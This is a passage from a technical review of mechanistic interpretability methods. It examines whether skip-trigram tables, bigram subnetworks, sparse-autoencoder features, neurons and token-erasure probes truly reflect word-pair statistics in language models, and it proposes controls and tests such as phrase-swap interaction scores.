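The tables also contain associations that the text lacks. English has "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but not "keep … in bay" or "keep … at mind". A single head cannot raise the logit of the last word in only the two correct phrases, because its effect is a product of two numbers, one for "keep" and the preposition and the other for "keep" and the last word. Suppose that "in" and "at" each give half their attention to "keep", and that "keep" adds 4 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay" when it receives full attention. The head then adds 2 to the logit of the last word in all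 four phrases. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors, which they call bugs, but did not measure how much they worsen the model's predictions. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) proposes an attention mechanism with a term for all three tokens at once, which could raise "keep … in mind" alone.

If a researcher reports "keep … in bay" from the weights, the report is correct even though the phrase has a low corpus score, because the weights do contain the association. The model as a whole may still predict well, since a low direct-path score for "bay" after "in" can cancel the association's effect. The researcher could check this with a behavioural score that measures whether adding "keep" earlier in a sentence makes "bay" more likely after "in".

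### The dispute over skip-trigrams

Elhage and colleagues describe their one-layer models as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models, whose tables one can read from the weights without running the model. Critics objected that a one-layer model is not mathematically equivalent to such an ensemble. A head's attention weights must sum to one over the whole context, so when one token gets more attention, the others get less. The effect of a skip-trigram therefore depends on the other tokens in the context.

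Their counterexample is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The last letter depends on the first two letters together. Knowing just one of them doesn't help, because T and F remain equally likely. No set of skip-trigrams can solve this task, but a single attention layer with two heads can:

| Text so far | Head 1 | Head 2 | Next letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C Q | attends to C, promotes T | attends to A, adds nothing | T |
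| A D Q | attends to D, promotes F | attends to A, adds nothing | F |
| B C Q | attends to B, adds nothing | attends to C, promotes F | F |
| B D Q | attends to B, adds nothing | attends to D, promotes T | T |

In head 1, B's attention score is so high that B receives all the attention whenever it is present, which stops the head from responding to C or D. In head 2, A has the same role.

In this example, the corpus counts don't match a weight that is essential to how the model works. T is no more likely in the text with C than without it, so the corpus score for "C … Q T" is zero, yet head 1 has a strong entry from C to T. Adding the two heads' OV tables would hide the mechanism, because C promotes T in one head and F in the other, and the sum would be zero, exactly matching the corpus score. Only a count of whole strings shows the regularity that the model uses.

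The critics also argued that the weights are hard to interpret without knowing what text the model is given. A head might make related nouns more likely in news articles but have no effect in computer code, because there it attends strongly to programming keywords, which add nothing to its output. Someone reading the head's skip-trigrams from the tables would not notice that they don't apply in code.

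One of the paper's authors replied that the example shows skip-trigrams competing for attention, and compared them to proteins. A protein's tendency to bind to another is real even if a third protein with a stronger tendency can block it. On this view, the tables are still the right description as long as the reader remembers the competition. The author added that "independent" in the paper referred to whole heads, not single skip-trigrams. The author also defended reading weights without a particular text in mind, arguing that an explanation that holds on familiar text may fail on unfamiliar text, where safety matters most.

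The critics are right about the mathematics, and the reply does not dispute it. It is still unclear how often such competition matters in models trained on real language. When comparing table entries with corpus statistics, it is safest to treat each entry as the effect a token would have if it received the attention, and to measure separately how much attention the token gets in real text. The reply also points to a good use for the corpus, since counts from the training text distinguish the correct "keep … in mind" from the mistaken "keep … in bay" and nothing in the weights does.

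Some practical problems remain even if competition is rare. Elhage and colleagues warn that QK scores for different current tokens are not comparable, because adding the same number to all the scores for one current token doesn't change its attention pattern, just as adding a constant to a row of logits doesn't change the probabilities. An entry can also be near zero because another head does the same job. *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods* (Wen et al., 2023) shows that in transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets, a layer's attention pattern can be nearly random while the network still works, and that ordinary training reaches very different solutions. The absence of a common collocation from a single head or matrix is therefore only weak evidence that the model hasn't learned it.

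### Token tables from deep models

Multiplying matrices is not enough to produce such tables for a full-sized model, because feedforward layers are nonlinear. A layer's response to a sum of signals is not the sum of its responses to each signal. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a truncated Taylor series to approximate each layer separately around each signal it receives, then takes a weighted average of the results. Doing this layer by layer splits the logits into a sum of contributions from paths between input and output, plus a remainder. A network with two blocks has four such paths, and each further block doubles the number.

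One method expands a model's computation into a series of terms plus a remainder. It builds a bigram table by evaluating the paths that connect a single input token to the next-token logits, for every token in the vocabulary. It has been applied to models from the GPT, Llama and OLMo families. Because the method uses only the weights, agreement between its tables and corpus counts would be good evidence that the model learned the word pairs in training. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, because the missing pairs could be on paths that the table leaves out or in the remainder, which doesn't generally vanish even with more terms.

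### Searching for a bigram model inside a transformer

Chang and Bergen searched for a set of weights that makes bigram predictions on its own, rather than reading a table from the weights and comparing it with bigrams. They used Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to about a billion weights.

Their method, continuous sparsification, keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a mask that multiplies each weight by a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these values to lower a loss that combines the cross-entropy between the bigram distribution and the masked model's predictions with a penalty for the share of weights kept. The program gradually pushes the values towards 0 or 1, until each weight is either kept or deleted. The mask doesn't cover the embeddings, the unembedding matrix or the normalisation parameters.

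With the best masks, the subnetworks' surprisals correlated with bigram surprisals at 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the full models. Among the Pythia models, the full-model correlation fell steadily with size, from 0.74 at 70 million parameters to 0.63 at a billion. Full models use much more context than the current token, so a low correlation does not indicate a failure. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) cites a finding that the correlation between Pythia's predictions and bigram probabilities peaks around training step 1,000 and then drops.

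The subnetworks can be very small. About 10 million weights were enough to reach nearly the highest correlation in every model, whatever its size. In Pythia 1B, 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of the weights the mask covers, gave a correlation of 0.959. Chang and Bergen repeated the search on snapshots from training. In Pythia 1B, the best match came at about step 4,000, well after the full model's predictions had started to move away from bigrams. After that, subnetworks of the same size matched the bigrams slightly less well. With 500,000 weights, the estimated correlation fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at the end of training.

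### Why the match alone shows little

A correlation above 0.95 is weaker evidence that the model contains a bigram model than it appears, because the match is partly a result of searching for weights that reproduce bigrams. For Pythia 1B, the mask keeps or deletes each of 805 million weights. Choosing which weights to keep is a form of training, and it can produce abilities the original network never had.

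Chang and Bergen tested this in an appendix by running the search on random networks. The correlations below are for masks with no penalty on size, which typically keep about half the weights:

| Network | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model with mask | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Random weights with mask | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings, with mask | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
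| Trained embeddings alone | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Trained embeddings with a fitted linear map | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |

In Pythia 1B, replacing every trained layer with random numbers lowered the correlation from 0.987 to 0.986. The embeddings and unembedding matrix evidently contain a lot of information about which tokens follow which, but the direct path can't use it in that form. Masking random weights can supply the missing connection. A single fitted matrix between the embeddings and the unembedding does nearly as well in the larger model. The high correlation therefore shows that the trained embeddings contain word-pair information, but it provides very little evidence about the layers in between.

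For the same reason, the location of the subnetworks is weak evidence. More of their weights are in the first feedforward layer than in any other, but Chang and Bergen found this in the untrained network too. They suggest this pattern may come from the architecture and the training objective, perhaps because gradients are larger in early layers.

A random network with trained embeddings can match bigrams if the mask keeps half its weights, but Chang and Bergen do not report whether it can when the mask keeps only 0.17%, as in the small subnetwork. If it cannot, the small subnetwork would be much better evidence that training had stored bigrams in the layers. That evidence would still not be conclusive, because specifying which 1.4 million of the 805 million weights to keep takes about 15 million bits. Turner and colleagues also cite Drori's finding that circuits in weight-sparse transformers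 could be small and interpretable and still misrepresent the model's computation.

Chang and Bergen also report no figure for a model based only on single-token frequencies, so it's hard to know how much of the 0.959 is due to word pairs.

### Evidence that the search did not optimise

Results that the mask was not trained to produce are better evidence. Chang and Bergen removed each bigram subnetwork from the full model and measured the loss on 1.2 million tokens of new text. The loss rose sharply, whereas removing a random set of weights with the same size and distribution over the parts of the model had almost no effect. Without its bigram subnetwork, GPT-2 large continued "This is a sentence that" with only line breaks, while the version with random deletions produced normal English.

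This shows that the model depends heavily on the chosen weights, but not that they store bigrams in particular, since removing them destroyed nearly all the model's abilities. The random sets may also be too weak a control. They match the subnetwork in location and number of weights, but not in the magnitude of those weights. If the mask tends to keep large weights, removing them might do more damage whatever they store. Deleting random weights of similar magnitude would test this.

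Chang and Bergen also trained masks to find the small set of weights that best preserves the full model's predictions, using a loss that doesn't involve bigrams. In Pythia 1B, such a subnetwork had 0.93% of the weights but contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork. This overlap was 15.3 times what chance would produce if both masks kept the same number of weights in each part of the model, and in the other four models it was 3.8 to 12.7 times chance. When the penalty forced these subnetworks to be very small, their predictions were also closer to bigram predictions than to the full model's.

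This is the strongest result, because a search with no bigram target found bigram-like predictions and many of the same weights. But the two searches are not fully independent, because they use the same algorithm on the same weights, and a bias toward large weights would also increase their overlap. In Pythia 1B, most of the bigram subnetwork also lies outside the other subnetwork.

The change in the residual stream is weaker support. Chang and Bergen measured how far they had to rotate each layer's activations to match the embeddings of the current tokens or the model's final activations. In the full GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the rotation to the current tokens from 0 to 56 degrees and reduced the rotation to the final activations from 71 to 46 degrees. The bigram subnetworks reproduced this pattern much better than random subnetworks. But a subnetwork that predicts the next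 token has to make this change somewhere, and many of the weights the mask kept are in the first layer.

Chang and Bergen found evidence that a small part of the weights is enough to make bigram predictions when isolated and is important to the full model. They do not make the broader claim that a full model makes bigram predictions in its early layers and then refines them, and they acknowledge that their search might be too powerful a probe.

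### Fitting a method to its yardstick

When a researcher fits a method to a corpus statistic, a match is evidence about the model only if the same fitting would fail on a model that hadn't learned the statistic. Multiplying the embedding and unembedding matrices involves no fitting, so even a moderate match on the direct path can be informative once the researcher has controlled for word frequency. A match means less when the fitting has more freedom, so a mask with hundreds of millions of choices can match almost perfectly and still provide little evidence. Im and colleagues avoided this problem by predicting the weights from the text instead of searching the model for a match.

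Testing on new text is not enough to detect the problem, because the same common pairs occur there. Chang and Bergen trained and evaluated their masks on OSCAR, a collection of web pages, where "of the" is frequent in any sample. Holding out words would be a stricter test. The researcher would fit the mask using only some of the current tokens and then check its predictions after the others. Trained embeddings might carry some of the pattern over to similar words, so the researcher would also have to run the test on a random network with the same embeddings.

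Another check is to fit a mask to a false statistic. The researcher could shuffle the bigram table so that each first token gets the next-token probabilities of another, equally common token. If a mask can reproduce the shuffled table as well as the real one, success with the real table reflects the power of the search. If it does much worse on the shuffled table, the difference measures how much the trained network contributed.

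## Checking claims about neurons and features that detect word combinations

A researcher who fits a mask to bigram statistics can find those statistics even in a partly random network. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem because they are trained to reproduce the model's activations, not corpus statistics. Researchers describe each learned feature by the text that activates it, such as "the phrase 'social security'". They can use collocation statistics to test such a description by choosing phrases that should activate the feature and similar word pairs that should not.

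### What a phrase detector has to do

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the vector. One widely studied SAE for GPT-2 small turns 768 numbers into 24,576 features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. Neurons, the hidden units of the feedforward layers, also have input and output weights, so researchers can test the same claims about them.

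A detector of "social security" should be active on the phrase and inactive when either word occurs without the other. In a left-to-right model, the activation to check is the one at "security", because at "social" the model has not yet processed the next word. But a unit that responds to "security" in any context is also active every time the phrase occurs, so a researcher cannot tell the two apart using only examples of the phrase.

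Descriptions of a unit's meaning have a similar weakness. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared neuron activity in pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. In all nine models they tested, activity was more similar between sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as "bank" for a lender and for a riverside, than between sentences with synonyms. In Llama-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning.

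Ait Hou and Hwa also found that 18% to 36% of the SAE features active on ambiguous words hardly distinguished between the senses. One of these features is publicly labeled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", yet it responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "church" and "kick". They conclude that it encodes word form. But it was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can't identify any particular word, even though it responds similarly to a word's different senses.

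### How many features follow single tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% reconstruct common bigrams. They attribute this to the training text, in which some short sequences are more than a million times as common as others. The activation at a position also closely resembles the one the model produces when it sees only the last few tokens. An SAE can therefore remove much of its total error by reconstructing frequent tokens and short phrases accurately.

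In layer 8, 76% of the features could be activated by a single token with no other context. Some of these features may still detect word combinations, since a feature for "social security" could also respond weakly to "security" alone. Most of the features responded to at least one of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens.

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is a lookup table that adds a fixed vector for the current token to the reconstruction, so the features only have to supply what the context changes. With this table, fewer than 5% of features responded strongly to any single token. The table does for activations roughly what subtracting log word frequency does for logits. It doesn't remove the effect of common bigrams, and they suggest tables for longer sequences as future work. They scored features by hand and found more complex ones with the table, but they scored only 20 per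 SAE and call the result preliminary.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, look for single-token features without running the model on any text. They multiply a feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix to see which tokens it responds to, and its decoder vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes. On average, 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "trust", "Trust" and "distrust", though these percentages depend on cutoffs set at the median of one layer. Removing a coherent feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of matched size.

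A low share of single-token features doesn't mean a high share of phrase features. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 randomly chosen features from an SAE for Qwen3.5-9B and classed 17.2% as high-level. They counted a feature as high-level only if its strongest examples shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain, so a perfect detector of "social security" would not qualify. When they trained an SAE on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, the share rose to 34.8%. Averaging may help researchers looking for topics, but it makes it harder to tell where in the passage a phrase occurred.

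### When a few tokens are enough

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that other researchers would have taken for signs of reasoning. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between written-out reasoning and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into ordinary text.

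Across 22 combinations, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features by at least 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect. In the 14 combinations reported in most detail, it raised the activation of 23% to 66% of the features by at least 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. Many of these features evidently respond to words such as "wait" or "but", which are common in written-out reasoning but also occur in other text.

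This test is too coarse for claims about phrases. Ma and colleagues inserted single tokens as well as two-token and three-token sequences, and classified each feature by its strongest result. A feature that detects the phrase "let us" would therefore count as driven by tokens. Someone testing a claim about phrases needs to report results for single words and whole phrases separately.

A language model then wrote counterexamples for 248 features that had passed the insertion test, looking for ordinary text that activated each feature and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the 248 met the criteria for genuine reasoning. Because the model had up to ten attempts per feature, it would help to know whether a feature with a known meaning could pass the same test. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning might be spread over many features.

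They offer a mathematical reason why SAEs may favour fixed cues. A common form of sparse training shrinks every feature value by a constant, say 0.5, and sets values below that constant to zero. A cue of size 2 stored in one direction shrinks to 1.5. If varied wording also has a total size of 2 but is spread over 100 directions, each has a typical size of 0.2, so nearly all of them become zero. A fixed phrase is a fixed cue, so by this argument an SAE should represent "social security" more readily than the many ways of describing a state pension.

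### Co-occurrence graphs around a feature

In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) recorded which tokens occur together near a feature's strong activations, instead of listing the tokens that activate it. They drew a graph for each of 2,048 features from one layer of GPT-2 small, linking two tokens if they occurred together at least three times. They sorted the features into ten clusters by graph similarity and measured purity, the share of features whose token type (symbols, letters, numbers or mixed) was the most common one in their cluster.

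The graphs scored 0.760 on purity, while a plain count of each feature's nearby tokens scored 0.854. Clustering by decoder vectors scored 0.754 but produced no cluster in which letters were the main type. If symbols are the main type in every cluster, purity equals the share of symbol features, so a single cluster of all the features would have scored about the same. By this measure, the graphs added almost nothing overall. They did isolate one cluster of mostly alphabetic features, which clustering by decoder vectors missed, but the plain token counts did better on that too.

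The text behind these graphs also makes them hard to use as evidence about collocations. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues generated 78,749 tokens from templates for computer code, emails, web addresses and several languages. Two tokens may occur together only because a template contains both, so the counts are a poor guide to how often they occur together in the model's training data. The edges are also raw counts, with no correction for how frequent each token is. A researcher could build graphs around random positions in the same text to see how much of the structure comes from the templates.

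### Earlier evidence for phrase detectors

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched Pythia models for neurons that detect 21 compound words, including "social security" and "prime factors". They used probes, which were simple classifiers limited to a few neurons. The negative examples kept one word of the compound and changed the other, so a neuron that responded to "security" alone would have failed. Many individual neurons separated the compounds from these examples almost perfectly.

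In a wider range of text, though, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", but in 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Every compound-word neuron had higher recall than precision, meaning it was better at responding to its compound than at staying inactive elsewhere.

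For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose summed activation separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else they observed. They explain this by superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons. Only one two-token phrase can end at any position, so many phrases can share neurons without being present at the same time. A model can therefore have a reliable signal for a phrase even if no single neuron detects it.

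Later studies dispute how much neurons mix unrelated things. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. During training, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself", so its final examples look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know this history. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the compound-word results, since a neuron can respond to many phrases across a corpus but to only one at a time.

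Shone and Dunlap also show why a test should cover a neuron's effect on the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The name doesn't appear in an automated description of the text that activates the neuron.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that short descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text. This comparison is a weak test of whether a neuron detects a phrase. Random text rarely contains the word "security", so the description "social security" could score well even if the neuron fired on "security" alone.

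The number of neurons involved can also grow with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, this number was about twenty times higher in the largest model than in the smallest, although the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

### Token erasure in words and names

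Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that a model joins such pieces into a unit. They trained linear probes to recover the current token and its neighbours from the activations at each position. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a multi-token word or name, but not at other tokens.

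The erasure score of a token sequence rises if the probes lose information about tokens inside the sequence between layers 1 and 9, and falls if they lose information about tokens outside it. A method based on this score extracted about 1,800 sequences from 500 Wikipedia articles for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities. For Llama-3-8b the share was only 5%, although the list also contained phrases such as "gold medalists". The method found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text.

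Feucht and colleagues say they have no authoritative reference for telling a real unit from an error of the method. Association scores could help. If erasure marks units that the model learned from the text, sequences with high erasure scores should have higher log odds ratios than equally frequent sequences with low erasure scores. The test should separate word pieces from whole words, because word pieces have high association scores anyway. Even a clear match would not show that the model has a dedicated feature for each unit, since erasure only shows that a linear probe can no longer recover the tokens.

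### Measuring whether two words interact

Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured whether the effect of two words together differs from the sum of their separate effects. They replaced the first word, the second word or both with a padding token and compared the model's outputs:

interaction = ‖output with both − output without the first − output without the second + output with neither‖ / ‖output with both‖

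The double bars denote the length of a vector. If each word contributes a fixed amount regardless of the other, the interaction is zero.

Singhvi and colleagues found that in BERT, a model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, words in the same multiword expression interacted more than average pairs at all the distances they tested. In GPT-2, this was true only when the words were further apart and further from the predicted token. They controlled for distance but compared the expressions with average pairs, so the difference could reflect how common or strongly associated the words are, not only that they form an expression.

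They also computed interactions from probabilities, which can create an interaction even when there is none in the logits. Suppose a token has a probability of 1% without either word, and each word adds 2 to its log odds. The probability is then about 7% with one word and 36% with both. The formula without the final division gives 36 − 7 − 7 + 1 = 23 percentage points, although neither word changes the other's effect on the log odds. Effects on the output are better measured in logits.

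### A test for phrase features

The researcher first chooses word pairs with high log odds ratios and finds frequency-matched controls. All the pairs should occur in natural sentences. The claim should state which phrase activates the feature, at which token, and how strong the response must be to count as active. If the researcher used some text to find the feature or set this threshold, the test should use different text.

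For each phrase, recall is the share of its occurrences on which the feature is active, and precision is the share of the feature's active positions that belong to the phrase. Precision, unlike recall, depends on what else is in the sample. If the sample has few uses of "security" outside the phrase, a feature that detects only that word will look precise. Precision therefore needs to be measured both on ordinary text, which can reveal unrelated triggers such as the German words, and on examples that share a word with the phrase.

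The next step is to replace one word of the phrase at a time. In this invented example, a researcher believes that a feature detects "social security", because the 20 examples that activate it most strongly all contain the phrase. The table compares the feature's average response at the second word with that of a real phrase detector.

| Text | Supposed phrase feature | Real phrase detector |
|---|---|---|
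| social security | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| office security | 7.9 | 0.5 |
| social policy | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| office policy | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Interaction | 0.1 | 7.5 |

The interaction is the response to the phrase, minus the responses to the two pairs that keep one of its words, plus the response to the pair with neither. For the supposed phrase feature, the interaction is 8.2 − 7.9 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.1. The feature's response to the phrase is almost exactly the sum of the separate words' effects, and nearly all of it comes from "security". The strongest examples were misleading because sorting by activation turned a slight preference for "social security" into a list containing only that phrase.

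Suppose the test text contains "social security" 100 times and "security" after other words 400 times, and the feature is active on 95 of the "social security" cases and 360 of the others. Recall is 95%, but precision is 95 out of 455, or 21%. If the researcher had used only random words as negative examples, precision could have been 100%.

Testing one replacement for each word is not enough. A neuron might add 0.6 for "social" and 0.6 for "security" and become active only when the total exceeds 1. It would pass the interaction test but would also respond when any other word that adds 0.6 comes before "security". The researcher should try many replacements, including synonyms and words that form other collocations, such as "national security". Paraphrases such as "state pension" should also activate the feature if the claim is that it detects the concept of social security, but not if the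 claim is that it detects only the phrase.

With enough pairs, the researcher can compare the interaction scores with the log odds ratios, which contrast four counts in the same way. The SAE's training could produce false agreement, because common phrases recur in its training text. The control is again an untrained copy of the model, with its own SAE trained on the same text.

### Why a strong association need not have its own feature

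"Kong" almost always follows "Hong", but a model can learn this without any unit that detects "Hong Kong". It only has to raise the logit of "Kong" after "Hong", and the weights that bigram subnetworks isolate in the first feedforward layer can do this using only the current token. An SAE feature could carry the same association if its encoder vector detected "Hong" and its decoder vector promoted "Kong". This feature would activate on "Hong" whatever word came next, so the swap test would correctly classify it as a single-token feature, even though it helps the model predict the collocation.

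Predictable pairs may even need less special processing. In BERT, Singhvi and colleagues found that pieces of the same word interacted less than other tokens, although these pieces are strongly associated. They suggest this is because context already makes the pieces predictable. Idioms such as "break a leg" are different, since their common words change meaning when they occur together. Association scores don't distinguish such idioms from other predictable pairs.

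For SAEs, pair frequency matters too. Ignoring the cost of an extra active feature, a dedicated feature for a pair lowers the total squared error by roughly

number of occurrences × (size of the activation that the other features miss)²

In the earlier example of four pairs, the rare name A occurs 5 times and the function words C occur 8,000 times. If the other features fail to reconstruct a component of size 3 for A and 0.5 for C, a feature for A lowers the total squared error by 45 and a feature for C lowers it by 2,000. Training therefore rewards a feature for C much more, although A's PMI is 17.6 bits and C's is 2.2. A researcher who looks for features only among the pairs with the highest PMI will find few, even if the SAE represents many common phrases.

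## Changing the training text to test whether the statistic is the cause

Word pair counts may not be the cause of an interpretability method's scores, even if the highest scores go to the pairs with the highest log odds ratios and this match remains after every control for word frequency. For example, "doctor" and "nurse" often occur together, but both also occur near "hospital" and "patient", and a model could relate them through these shared neighbours alone. A researcher can test this by changing how often "doctor" and "nurse" occur together in the training text, retraining the model and checking whether the association changes.

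### How a correlation can point the wrong way

Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, show how misleading a correlation can be. They trained small networks on strings of symbols generated by random automata, then compared the networks' predictions for a chosen symbol with the true probabilities. An automaton is a simple machine that moves between states, here with fixed probabilities, and emits a symbol at each move. In one version, each automaton produced the chosen symbol as often as it naturally would. In the other, the researchers set exactly how many times the symbol appeared in each training set.

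When the researchers set the count, the networks' error fell as the symbol became more common. When the count varied naturally, the error rose until the symbol occurred about 250 times, then fell. The automata that rarely produced the symbol tended to be easier to learn for other reasons. Someone with only the natural data would have concluded that, up to about 250 occurrences, more examples make a symbol harder to learn.

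In natural text, many strong collocations come from names, legal formulas and other stock phrases, where the surrounding words are predictable too. If a method gives higher scores in predictable text, its scores will rise with PMI even if it doesn't measure attraction between words.

### Removing co-occurrences and training again

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested real language models by editing their training data. They used OLMo 2 because its developers publish the training data, its order and snapshots of the model. For facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", they found the snapshot at which the model first answered correctly. They then went back to the previous snapshot, replaced every document mentioning both "Paris" and "France" in the next batch of data, and repeated that part of the training.

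The model learned fewer of the targeted facts, while its accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the co-occurrences contributed to the learning. But accuracy on the targeted facts was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer would give. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the model may also have learned from earlier batches, from chains of documents that link the two words, or from words with similar representations.

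They also tried removing every document that mentioned either word, which suppressed the learning completely. But this replaced 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents, compared with 0.5% to 4.7% when they targeted only co-occurrences, and it removed nearly all the text about France along with the association between "France" and "Paris". The result therefore can't separate the effect of the pair from the effect of word frequency.

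A model's memory of an exact string can depend more directly on specific training text than its association between two words, such as Paris and France. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) examined 177 cases in which a model had memorised an email address during fine-tuning. The researchers removed training text containing the names in these addresses and retrained the model from the previous snapshot. In all but 10 cases, the retrained model had not memorised the address. Few other passages would teach a model a particular email address, whereas many different sentences can connect Paris with France.

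The main obstacle to such experiments is the amount of computation they require. Nadkarni and colleagues cite an earlier study that removed 30% of the training data and trained a new model from scratch, but they had enough computing power to repeat only 150 steps of training for the 7-billion-parameter model and 500 for the 1-billion-parameter one. They also needed several runs per condition because repeating the same training on the same data gave different results, which they attribute to how the work is distributed across processors. A small change in one word pair's score could easily be noise of this kind.

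### From pair counts to a circle of months

For some models, researchers can calculate the effect of an edit instead of retraining. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, do this for word embeddings. They wanted to explain why language models represent the months of the year as points on a circle. Their starting point is a table they call the normalised co-occurrence matrix, which has one entry for every pair of words:

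M(a,b) = (P(a,b) − P(a)P(b)) / (½ × (P(a,b) + P(a)P(b)))

P(a,b) is the probability that the two words occur together in a window, and P(a)P(b) is what it would be if they were independent. The entry is the excess over independence, divided by the average of the two probabilities. It depends only on the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrence, as PMI does, and it is close to PMI when that ratio is close to 1. But it can never go beyond 2 or −2:

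| Observed ÷ expected | PMI (natural logarithm) | Matrix entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | minus infinity | −2 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 150 | 5.0 | 1.97 |
| 200,000 | 12.2 | 2.00 |

The last two rows have the ratios of the ordinary collocation and the rare name from the earlier four-pair example. Their PMI values are far apart, while their entries in the matrix are almost equal. This makes the matrix much easier to approximate with short vectors, but it also means the theory describes loose associations between words better than it describes strong collocations.

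Word2vec learns approximately the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, and multiplying it by the matrix scales every number by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. A word's embedding consists of its entries in the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue's size. If the embedding has enough dimensions and the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, the dot product of two words' embeddings equals their entry in the matrix.

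The explanation of the circle rests on the assumption that the collocation score of two months depends only on the interval between them, so January and March would have the same score as June and August. In Wikipedia, the scores follow this rule closely and fall off roughly exponentially with the interval.

This invented example uses the four seasons to show how the circle arises. Each season has a score of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its neighbours and 0.1 with the opposite season. The last three columns show the embedding after subtracting the average of the four vectors.

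| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| Autumn | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.27 |

The list (1, 0, −1, 0) is positive for spring and negative for autumn. Multiplying it by the spring row of scores gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, the autumn row gives −0.9, and the other two rows give zero. The result is 0.9 times the original list, so the list is an eigenvector. Each row of scores is the row above it shifted by one place, so shifting the list by one place gives another eigenvector, (0, 1, 0, −1), with the same eigenvalue. Used as coordinates, the two lists place the seasons at four equally spaced points around a circle, in the right order.

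With twelve months, the lists become a cosine wave and a sine wave that each complete one cycle per year. The sum of the scores for month m contains one term for the month k places later and one for the month k places earlier. The two have the same score, and

cos(x + y) + cos(x − y) = 2 cos(x) cos(y)

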